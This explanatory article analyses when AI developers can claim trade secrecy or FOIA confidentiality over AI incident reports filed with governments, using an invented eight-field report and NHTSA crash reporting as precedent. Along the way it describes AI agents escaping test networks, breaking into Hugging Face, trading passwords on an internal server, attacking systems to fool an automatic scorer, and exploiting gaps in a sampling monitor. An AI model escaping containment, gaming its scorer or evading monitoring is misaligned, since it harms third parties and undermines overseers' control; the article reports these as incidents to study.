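# Trade secret claims over information in AI incident reports submitted to governments

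## What in an AI incident report might a company call a trade secret?

An AI incident report is a developer's account to a public authority of an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. Governments have only recently begun to collect these reports. California has required them from developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, the European Commission receives them under the European Union's AI Act, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Federal agencies still receive some reports. In October 2026, the developer Anthropic told the government that a model under test had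 filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

The largest incident made public so far involved AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out many steps by itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their closed test network and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according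 to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

A company that files an AI incident report can claim that parts of it are trade secrets or confidential business information and ask the government to withhold those parts from the public.

### Trade secrets and confidential business information

American law has two main definitions of a trade secret, and they are nearly the same. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court, relies on a definition in the U.S. Code (2021) that has the same two conditions and a long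 list of what can qualify, including formulas, designs, methods, processes and computer code. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, splits the test into three elements by requiring that the information is actually secret, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that it derives value from being secret.

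The requirement that a trade secret have value matters most for incident reports, because a fact can be secret, closely guarded and embarrassing but still be of no use to a competitor.

Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret in principle, but some claims are much easier to make than others. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary on a lawsuit over California's training-data disclosure law, Hattingh (2026) observes that "nuts and bolts" details such as a recipe or manufacturing instructions are the easiest to claim, because a rival who reads them can copy the product. General descriptions reveal less. In Hattingh's example, a developer with a new rule of thumb for filtering its training data could disclose that it filters the data without revealing the rule.

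Confidential business information (CBI) is commercial information that a company keeps private, whether or not it meets the definition of a trade secret. Examples include the launch date of an unannounced product and the fee a company pays a testing contractor. The boundaries of these categories vary by statute, and the term "trade secret" itself has a narrower meaning in federal public-records law than in the definitions above.

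### An invented report with eight fields

In this invented example, a developer is testing a coding agent, which writes and runs software largely on its own. The agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's server. The developer then files a report with eight fields.

| Field | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| 1. Dates | The agent left the test environment on 3 March. The developer noticed on 12 March. |
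| 2. Model name and version | An unreleased coding model, with its internal name and version number. |
| 3. What the agent did | It found a password in a public code archive, logged in to another company's server and copied files that it needed for its task. |
| 4. Harm to others | The other company shut the server down for two days and replaced its passwords. |
| 5. Task instructions and surrounding software | The full text of the task, the agent's tools, and the program that let it keep working for 30 hours. |
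| 6. Monitoring | A second AI model read one in fifty of the agent's sessions. It ignored traffic to an internal server for software downloads, which was the agent's way out. |
| 7. Suspected cause in training | Earlier training tasks gave full marks for any correct result, even one that the agent reached by going around a blocked connection. The entry includes the tasks and the scoring formula. |
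| 8. Corrective measures | The developer closed the route, extended the monitor to every session and changed the scoring. The entry includes the new formula and the alert thresholds. |

Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations in the summer of 2026.

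### What a competitor could gain, and what everyone else could learn

**Dates and harm** have almost no claim to secrecy, because learning that a server went down in March doesn't help a rival build a better model. They do help outsiders see how long the developer took to notice the incident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident has a timeline that runs to the minute, which shows that the warnings began well before the intrusion. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a test run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer notes that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay, which they could do only because they had the dates.

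To be a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is unknown to people who could profit from using it, in practice competitors. Companies have reason to fear that disclosure will expose them to liability, but that risk alone doesn't make the information a trade secret. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

Facts about harm are also hard for the developer to claim as a trade secret because the injured company knows them too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events in its own records. OpenAI could hardly have claimed those facts as its secret. If anyone has a confidentiality interest in field 4, it is the injured company, which may not want the public to know how its servers are connected.

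**The model's name** reveals nothing secret if the model is already on sale. If it is not, rivals could learn from the name that a new model exists and perhaps how far along it is, which seems more like confidential business information (CBI) than a trade secret. OpenAI named one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but described the other, which did most of the damage, only as an internal research model. Customers need the name to know whether the product they use caused the incident, and researchers need it to connect separate reports about the same model.

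**What the agent did** reveals something about the model's capabilities but little about how to build one. Other developers can use this information immediately. For example, OpenAI's agents had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board to trade passwords and techniques. Any developer with a similar server can check it for the same behavior.

**The task instructions and surrounding software** are harder to judge. A developer may have spent months working out how to phrase tasks and which tools to supply, and a rival could copy the result in an afternoon. But investigators also need the instructions to work out what kind of event took place. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, defines a control incident as one in which an agent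 takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Nobody can check whether an action was uninstructed without seeing the instructions. OpenAI left the prompt out of its public account, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The test, ExploitGym, comes with standard prompts that a developer can use word for word or adapt. An adapted prompt might be a trade secret, but a standard one could not be, because it is available to every user of the test.

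**Monitoring, suspected cause and corrective measures** support the strongest claims. In the invented report, these entries contain a scoring formula, a list of training tasks and a set of alert thresholds, all of which are "nuts and bolts" in Hattingh's sense. The account of what the monitor missed could also qualify. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act extends the definition to "negative" information, such as costly research showing that a process does not work, because a competitor who has it can avoid repeating the failed work.

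These three fields are also the most useful for prevention. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information: stopping a past harm from recurring, identifying new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. Dates and harm give an insurer some of what it needs for its estimate, and field 3 may expose a new risk. To prevent a recurrence or evaluate a safeguard, another developer needs to know what failed, why, and what the first developer did about it. This information is both commercially valuable and useful for prevention because the same knowledge, such as a method that stops agents from escaping, saves a competitor money and makes its systems safer.

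Not every such claim is a good one, since much depends on how detailed the information is. OpenAI published material on all three subjects without any obvious loss. It disclosed that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and much less on research runs, and that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Any developer can use that information by looking for impossible tasks in its own tests. The general approach to monitoring is not an industry secret either. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models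 under test, as Johnson reported. A company could plausibly protect the specific thresholds, wording and formulas it uses.

So field 7 could take two forms. The developer could write only that training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, or it could add the tasks and the formula. The general form gives away little and may be enough to tell other developers where to look, but the Hugging Face case gives some reason to doubt that it is enough to get the cause right. OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, read about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI had given them and reached a different view. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Telling these motives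 apart required the underlying records. Hiding the answers would guard against the first motive, but a developer guarding against the second would also have to protect the scorer.

Competitors already share some of this information with each other. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with protections for intellectual property. Sharing in confidence does not by itself destroy a trade secret, but a member that has told its main rivals about a weakness would struggle to argue that it loses a competitive advantage when those rivals read about it in a public report.

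### Security is a different reason for withholding

Some details in an incident report are dangerous to publish even though they have no commercial value. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI privately told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's first public account mentioned software of that type without naming the product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI named the product in late July and that JFrog confirmed it had fixed the flaw. If the details had come out before the fix, anyone could have used them against other companies running the same software.

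None of this was OpenAI's trade secret. The product belonged to another company, and the people at risk were that company's customers. Security and trade secrecy also differ in how long they give a reason to withhold information. A security concern about a software flaw usually fades once users have installed the fix, so delaying publication can address it. A trade secret can last as long as competitors don't know it.

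A single field can raise both commercial and security concerns. If the invented report became public while the monitor still ignored the download server, a rival might learn something about monitoring, and an attacker would learn where they could avoid detection. After the repair, only the commercial objection remains, and the company should have to justify it separately. If a company marks all of field 6 "confidential" without giving a reason, readers can't tell which objection the company is raising or when that objection expires.

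### Who withholds what from whom

Three different acts go by the name of keeping a trade secret, and their effects on safety differ.

A company may withhold a fact from the government. In the invented case, the developer would leave field 7 blank, so officials could not assess the cause or warn anyone about it. Officials can also lack information for other reasons, for example when an incident falls below the reporting threshold and the company has no duty to file.

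The company might instead fill in all eight fields, and the government might withhold some from the public. If a journalist asks for the report, the agency blacks out fields 6 to 8. Officials can still act on the withheld information, but other developers cannot. Hattingh, writing about training data, thinks it plausible that disclosure to regulators alone could meet some of the public interest. For incidents, that depends on whether the regulator shares the lessons with other developers, and GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

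The third act is redacting a document that the law requires the company itself to publish, such as the safety framework California requires from large developers. The company makes the initial redactions before the public sees the document. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident fits none of these descriptions. GovAI describes the investigations into that incident as voluntary, and a company that publishes voluntarily can leave out a prompt without claiming it is a trade secret.

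The federal guide from NIST, NSA and CISA also lists notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate steps. In practice, though, one step affects the other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear competitive disadvantage. A company has less choice about a mandatory report, but it still decides how much detail to put in field 7, and if it expects its scoring formula to be published, it will probably write one sentence rather than ten pages.

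## When may a US federal agency withhold a company's report from the public?

Suppose the developer in the invented example writes the ten pages anyway and sends its report to a federal agency. Anyone can then ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 statute that requires federal agencies to release their records on request. The person who asks is called the requester, and the company that supplied the information is called the submitter. FOIA covers records companies send to an agency as well as those the agency writes itself. It doesn't apply to state governments, so a report filed only in California falls under California's rules.

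An agency can refuse a request if the information falls within one of nine exemptions. A requester who disagrees can sue, and the agency then has to prove that the exemption applies. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so it might have to release field 1 of a company's report even if it can withhold field 7.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold business information if it consists of "trade secrets" or if it is "commercial or financial information" that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". Since 2016, the agency has usually also had to show that releasing the information would do some harm.

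### What the exemption covers

The term "trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in the laws that companies use to sue each other. Until 1983, courts generally used a broad definition from the Restatement, an influential summary of American common law, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that decides many FOIA cases, then adopted a stricter one in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024), by the law professor Varadarajan, explains that a trade secret under that ruling is a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a business uses to make or process goods and that took innovation or substantial effort to produce. The secret must relate directly to production, so a customer list is at most confidential commercial information under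 FOIA, even though it can be a trade secret in a lawsuit between companies.

In the invented report, the scoring formula in field 7 fits this definition well, because the developer used it to make a model. The hole in the monitor's coverage doesn't fit. The lesson that the old scoring taught the agent to go around obstacles probably doesn't fit either, because the developer doesn't make anything with it, though state law might protect it as "negative" information.

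Everything else in the report has to qualify as commercial or financial information. It must also come from a "person", which includes a company but not a federal agency, so an agency's own conclusions about an incident fall outside the exemption. The company's data stay protected when the agency copies them into its own documents, as the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 in a case about records of the Boeing 737 Max. Finally, the information must be either "privileged", meaning covered by a legal privilege such as the one between lawyer and client, or "confidential". Litigants seldom dispute the meaning of "financial", but they do dispute "confidential" and, increasingly since 2019, "commercial".

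### The competitive-harm test, 1974 to 2019

For 45 years, keeping information private was not enough to make it "confidential" in most cases. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential only if its release would either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Later courts also treated information as confidential if its release would make an agency's program less effective, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019).

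An AI developer could probably have met the competitive-harm test for its scoring formula, but would have struggled to meet it for the date it noticed an incident.

The D.C. Circuit revisited the National Parks test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a dispute over safety reports that a consortium of nuclear utilities had prepared. The court kept the test for information that companies had to give the government, but let agencies withhold any commercial information that companies volunteered and did not customarily release to the public. Under that rule, an AI developer that voluntarily reported an incident to a federal agency could have kept the commercial parts secret almost automatically, while one that reported under a legal duty would have had to rely on one of the harm tests.

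### Argus Leader and the ordinary meaning of "confidential"

The Supreme Court ended the competitive-harm test in June 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper investigating fraud in the federal food-stamp program, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all participating stores and each store's annual food-stamp sales over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the sales figures.

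The department first relied on Exemption 3, which covers information that another federal statute keeps secret, and lost on appeal in 2014. Back in the trial court, it argued that the figures would help the stores' competitors. The judge held a two-day trial, heard from representatives of three retail chains and an officer of a grocers' association, and found the predicted harm speculative. The department did not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, appealed in its place. The institute lost in the appeals court but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

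Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that FOIA does not define "confidential", so the Court asked what the word ordinarily meant when Congress enacted the statute in 1966. Dictionaries of the time defined it as "private" or "secret" and did not mention competitive harm. The D.C. Circuit had based its competitive harm requirement on selected pieces of legislative history, a method the Court rejected where the words of a statute are clear. The Court also saw no good reason for the word to have a very different meaning when a company must submit information than when it volunteers it.

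The newspaper also argued for keeping a harm test because Congress had used similar phrases in later statutes, apparently content with how courts read them. The Court replied that those statutes are not evidence of what Congress meant in 1966. Its other argument was the tradition of reading FOIA's exemptions narrowly. The Court answered that judges must give exemptions a fair reading and may not add limits that the text does not contain.

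The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The owner must keep the information private, because information that is shared freely can hardly be called confidential. The Court did not decide whether information stays confidential when the government has promised nothing, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised in its regulations to protect the sales figures.

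Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the old test demanded too much of companies. But he would have let agencies withhold information only if its release would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He feared that officials would otherwise withhold information out of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* observed that the majority never mentioned the newspaper's fraud investigation. It also predicted that the ruling's effect would vary by agency, depending on how readily each promises secrecy.

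The change makes a large difference for AI incident reports. A developer that reports its monitoring failures to an agency under a promise of confidentiality, and otherwise keeps them private, can now call them "confidential" without explaining how a rival could use them.

### What the agency said when it received the report

In October 2019, the Justice Department, which advises other agencies on FOIA, turned the ruling into three questions in its *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*. An agency first asks whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. If not, the information is not confidential. If so, the agency asks whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality when it received the information. If it did, the information is confidential.

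If the government gave no assurance of secrecy, the agency asks whether the government indicated, when the company submitted the report, that it would publish the information. If it did, and no other strong factor favours secrecy, the company could not reasonably expect secrecy and the information is not confidential. If the government said nothing, the information is confidential.

An agency can decide whether a company customarily keeps information private by using what it already knows about the company, asking the company, or looking at general practice in the industry. Industry practice could matter for AI because several developers have published timelines and causes of their own incidents, which weakens a claim that developers customarily keep this information private.

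An agency can expressly assure a company of confidentiality in a letter, a notice on a website or a regulation. For implied assurances, the Department of Justice borrowed a test from *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), a Supreme Court case about when the FBI's informants could expect confidentiality without an explicit promise. The Court refused to presume confidentiality for every informant and looked at circumstances such as the crime and the informant's continuing relationship with the government. By analogy, an agency that has protected similar business records for years has implicitly promised to keep doing so. If it has regularly published them, companies should expect publication unless the agency tells them otherwise.

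Under this guidance, information loses its confidential character when a company submits it if the agency said beforehand that it would publish that information. This is the most useful part of the guidance for AI incident reports. Federal agencies have little history of handling these reports, so neither side can say much about past practice. If the White House task force's reporting form states which fields the government will publish, that statement could settle more disputes than years of litigation over competitive harm. Otherwise, under the guidance, most of the private commercial details will count as confidential.

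This approach could fail in court, because the guidance is the executive branch's reading of the law and the Supreme Court has not decided whether an assurance of privacy is necessary. If courts hold that it is, a notice of publication will defeat the company's claim. If they hold that the owner only needs to have kept the information private, a company could argue that it did so by sharing it only with the agency, and that the agency's plans are irrelevant. The agency could reply that a company is not keeping information private when giving it to someone who has promised to publish it. This reply is stronger against a company that volunteered its report than against one that was legally required to file.

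A notice is also less effective against a claim that information is a trade secret in the strict sense. The department's three questions are for interpreting the word "confidential", which appears in the part of Exemption 4 that covers commercial and financial information. A separate statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose some business information without legal authority.

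### When is an account of an accident "commercial"?

Because information now qualifies as "confidential" so easily, requesters have turned to disputing whether it is "commercial". Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, won an important ruling on this in 2023, after it asked for records of the federal government's purchase of pentobarbital for executions. The Bureau of Prisons had withheld the suppliers' names, arguing that the suppliers would lose business because of protests and bad publicity. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, Judge Pillard (2023) rejected that argument for the D.C. Circuit. She wrote that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Commercial damage from its release isn't enough, because otherwise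 an agency and a contractor could hide almost anything embarrassing by agreeing to keep it secret.

On 30 July 2025, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025). Journalists had asked for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, race and sex. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected to release. The court held that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and a count of employees meets neither test.

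The contractors' best argument was that staff numbers reveal how much a company can sell. Allied Universal, for example, sells security guards' hours, so its number of guards gives some indication of its capacity. The court found the connection too indirect, because the reports left out wages, schedules, work locations and overheads. It ordered the reports released, though it disagreed with the trial judge's view that only commercially valuable information qualifies. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, proof of competitive harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that information is commercial.

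These rulings would help a requester who wants an AI incident report, but older cases favour the company. The D.C. Circuit has treated product safety information as commercial since 1983, when it decided that health and safety data from medical device makers qualified. In an earlier round of *Critical Mass*, it said the same of reports describing safety problems at nuclear plants. Pillard relied on both decisions as sound examples, and Johnstone included records of a product's health and safety experience in his list of commercial information. An account of how a coding agent left its test environment closely resembles a report on a problem at a power plant. A developer could argue that the account documents an unfavourable attribute of something the company sells or intends to sell.

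A requester could answer with two decisions by trial courts in New York that Varadarajan cites. One held that consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial, even though they concerned a product on the market. The other reached the same conclusion about a company's compliance program, including its internal analysis of misconduct. An explanation of why staff dismissed an alert seems closer to an analysis of misconduct than to sales figures or a product specification. So the same incident report could contain technical findings about the agent that are probably commercial and an account of management failures that probably isn't.

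The appeals court ruled in CREW's favour but sent the case back without deciding whether the suppliers' names were commercial on some other ground. In March 2024, the trial judge held that they were, because a name on a government contract reveals that the company has made a sale, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2024). Litigants still contest every element. The State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026) lists "commercial", "obtained from a person" and confidentiality among the issues in an appeal that the Sixth Circuit decided in May 2026.

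### The return of harm

Congress amended FOIA in 2016 because it was concerned that agencies were overusing the law's exemptions. An agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. This foreseeable-harm requirement applies to requests filed after 30 June 2016. The *Argus Leader* had filed its request years earlier, so the Supreme Court did not consider the requirement in the newspaper's case. Varadarajan points out that the Justice Department's 2019 guidance on Exemption 4 did not mention the requirement either. The attorney general did stress its importance in new FOIA guidelines in 2022.

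Trial courts soon disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a judge in California held that it protects confidentiality itself. On this view, the requirement to show harm changes nothing, because releasing confidential information always destroys its confidentiality. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a judge in Washington required genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests, much as Justice Breyer had proposed.

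Judge Chin agreed with the Washington judge in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the first appellate ruling on the question. Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted records about Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for a fatal muscle disease. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had unanimously recommended against approving the drug because of deficiencies in the clinical studies, but a senior official overruled them. The agency released more than 45,000 pages and redacted parts of the study reports. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency had to show foreseeable harm to those interests. The court reasoned that if the exemption protected confidentiality itself, every confidential record would automatically meet the harm requirement Congress had added.

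The court accepted that argument but still ruled against Seife. Sarepta's chief of staff explained in sworn declarations how competitors could use the redacted details to design their own studies, take shortcuts in development and predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court found this evidence sufficient. The harm no longer has to be substantial, as it did under National Parks, and the court declined to require a measurable loss in the information's value. It also held that FOIA has no exception for cases in which disclosure would serve public health.

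A requester seeking an incident report may be able to show that other developers urgently need to know why a monitor failed. Under *Seife*, the court does not weigh that need against the company's commercial harm. The agency can therefore withhold a detail that could prevent a serious accident elsewhere, even if disclosing it would cause the company only a small loss.

Agencies must produce evidence of foreseeable harm. In a suit by the group Freedom Watch over records about the drug Levaquin, a federal judge refused to rule on the FDA's claimed exemptions because the government had offered no such evidence, according to the opinion published by LAW.co. The judge left the agency free to try again. However, courts seem willing to accept a company's explanation of how a rival could use its methods. In August 2026, a trial court let the Department of Agriculture's food-safety service withhold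 parts of an accounting methodology and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to support a "climate-friendly" beef label, according to LAW.co's summary, *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court found that releasing those parts would foreseeably cause competitive harm.

It is less clear whether harm to a company's reputation counts. In the pentobarbital case, the D.C. Circuit ruled that bad publicity cannot make information commercial. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge first found the names commercial for a different reason, then accepted harassment, threats and negative publicity "leading to commercial decline" as the foreseeable harm. If other courts follow that reasoning, an AI developer could use embarrassment to help justify secrecy, provided it first shows that the information is commercial for some other reason.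 This seems hard to reconcile with Pillard's warning against treating public scrutiny as a reason to withhold information. But her opinion concerned the meaning of "commercial", and *Seife* refers to commercial or financial interests without limiting them to competition.

Other parts of the requirement remain unsettled. The Ninth Circuit did not need to apply it in the Labor Department case, and left open whether the Trade Secrets Act counts as a law that prohibits disclosure. If the Act does, an agency might be able to withhold some business information without showing any harm. In July 2026, industry groups asked the D.C. Circuit, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit* (2026), to uphold a ruling that releasing even part of a monitor's report on a financial institution would cause foreseeable harm. That case involves Exemption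 8, which covers the supervision of financial institutions, but a decision on partial release could influence how courts treat redacted incident reports.

Varadarajan argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for companies to hide damaging information, and that the rulings in the CREW and Seife cases could limit the damage if other courts adopt them. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision supports her on the meaning of "commercial". Her optimism about the new harm requirement seems only partly justified. She acknowledges that it is weaker than the old test and that several appeals courts have decided Exemption 4 cases since 2019 without mentioning it. Bills to restore the competitive-harm test have failed. In both the CREW and Seife cases, the court adopted the stricter reading, but the agency still withheld most of what it wanted to.

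### The eight-field report, with a promise and with a notice

The table gives the likely results in two cases where a journalist requests the invented report. In one, the agency's form promised to keep everything confidential, and in the other, it said the agency would publish all eight fields. The developer has kept the whole report private in both. The results apply the Justice Department's three questions, *Seife* and the recent rulings on "commercial", but not the Trade Secrets Act or other exemptions.

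| Field | After a promise of confidentiality | After a notice of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | Probably release | Release |
| 2. Model name and version | Withhold while the model is unannounced | Release |
| 3. What the agent did | Uncertain | Release |
| 4. Harm to others | Probably release | Release |
| 5. Task instructions and surrounding software | Withhold, except for standard prompts | Release most; the software may be a trade secret |
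| 6. Monitoring | Probably withhold the technical details | Release |
| 7. Suspected cause in training | Withhold the tasks and formula; the general finding is uncertain | Release the general finding; the tasks and formula may be trade secrets |
| 8. Corrective measures | Withhold the new formula and alert thresholds; probably release the rest | Release all but the new formula, which may be a trade secret |

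If the developer kept the information private and the government promised to do the same, the journalist has little room to dispute that it is "confidential". The journalist has to argue instead that the information isn't "commercial" or that releasing it would do no harm. Both arguments work well for the dates, which describe no sale or profit and are of no use to a rival. The developer could still cite the nuclear cases and say that the date of a product's failure is part of its safety record, but it would then have to explain how release would hurt its business.

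The model's name is commercial information because it points to a future product, and a competitor could use it to guess the developer's plans, as Sarepta feared its rivals would. That harm ends when the developer announces the model, so a journalist who requests the name again after the announcement should receive it.

The outcome for Field 3 is the hardest to predict. The field describes the agent's behavior in detail, which would count as commercial information under the older safety cases. The competitive harm from release is small, but *Seife* requires only some harm, so a developer that can name one concrete advantage a rival would gain might keep the entire entry secret. If the developer can point only to bad publicity, the result depends on whether the court accepts the reasoning from the end of the pentobarbital case.

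Exemption 4 may give little protection to the injured company in field 4. Under *Seife*, the exemption protects the submitter's interests, and the injured company did not submit the report.

In fields 5 to 8, the agency has to separate the valuable details from the general description. A standard prompt fails the first question because nobody keeps it private, but the text of an adapted prompt probably passes. The agency can easily withhold the formula in field 7. The case for withholding the sentence that says training rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles is less clear, because that sentence reveals something about how the developer trains models but gives a rival little to copy.

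The notice reverses most of these results. Under the department's third question, the developer could not reasonably expect the agency to keep any of the eight fields confidential. The developer could then rely only on the trade-secret category, which is narrowly defined. A scoring formula is a tool for making a model, so it could qualify, and the program that kept the agent working for 30 hours might too. Alert thresholds are a tool for watching a model, not for making one, so they would probably become public, which could help an attacker stay below them. An agency that promises to publish everything may therefore commit to releasing details that it has good security reasons to withhold.

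A better form would limit the notice to certain fields. The agency could announce that it will publish the dates, the agent's actions, the harm and a plain-language account of the cause and the repair, and it could ask for formulas, task texts and thresholds in a confidential annex. The developer would know before filing what would become public, and the agency would not have to argue about competitive harm for each sentence. The notice would have to be on the form before the reports arrive, because the department's test depends on what the government indicated when the company submitted the information. An agency that promised confidentiality, or said nothing, can't fix that by announcing after a serious incident that it intends to publish.

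## How is a confidentiality claim made, and how did Tesla's fare in court?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, already tells companies on its reporting form which fields it will publish. It has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems since it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). These reports are the closest American precedent for AI incident reports. Tesla has repeatedly asked NHTSA to keep information about its crashes secret. The Washington Post sued for some of what NHTSA withheld, and a federal trial court in Washington ruled on the dispute in March 2026.

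### The crash report and its three confidential fields

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need a human driver to pay attention throughout. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

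Before the order, NHTSA had few timely reports of such crashes, and what it received varied by manufacturer, according to its page about the order. In its 2026 notice on the collection, the agency calls the reports a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems. Outsiders can also use them to check what companies publish about themselves. In a letter, Senator Markey's office criticised Tesla for counting a crash against its "Full Self-Driving" software only if the software was on within five seconds of the crash, a much shorter window than NHTSA's.

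NHTSA tells companies in the order that, with three exceptions, nothing on the form can be confidential business information. It intends to publish those answers and "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary", and it cites *Argus Leader* as the reason for putting this in writing. Its justification is that police forces and public crash databases already make this kind of information widely available. A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields:

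- the version of the automation system in the vehicle;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as certain roads, speeds or weather;
- the narrative, a written description of what happened.

These exceptions predate the 2025 amendment, although Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) attributes them to the June 2025 version. In an earlier summary of driver-assistance crashes, NHTSA recorded that several companies had already claimed confidentiality for the same three fields. The amendment changed which crashes companies report and how quickly. Under the previous version, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), companies had one day to report a serious crash. They also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious consequence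 was that a vehicle needed towing, a requirement that no longer applies.

### Marking the report and writing the letter

To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside each field it wants to protect. For the version and the operating conditions, the software then hides the whole answer in the public copy. For the narrative, the company must also bracket the specific words it considers confidential. If it ticks the box but omits the brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the text.

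The company must also email a request to NHTSA's chief counsel, with an unredacted copy of the report, a redacted copy, and a certificate in which a company official vouches for the claim. Under Part 512, the agency's general rules on confidential information, the company must describe the information, name the legal standard it relies on, explain why the information meets that standard, and state how long it should stay secret. This explanation is the substantiation for the claim. One letter can cover every report the company files at the same time.

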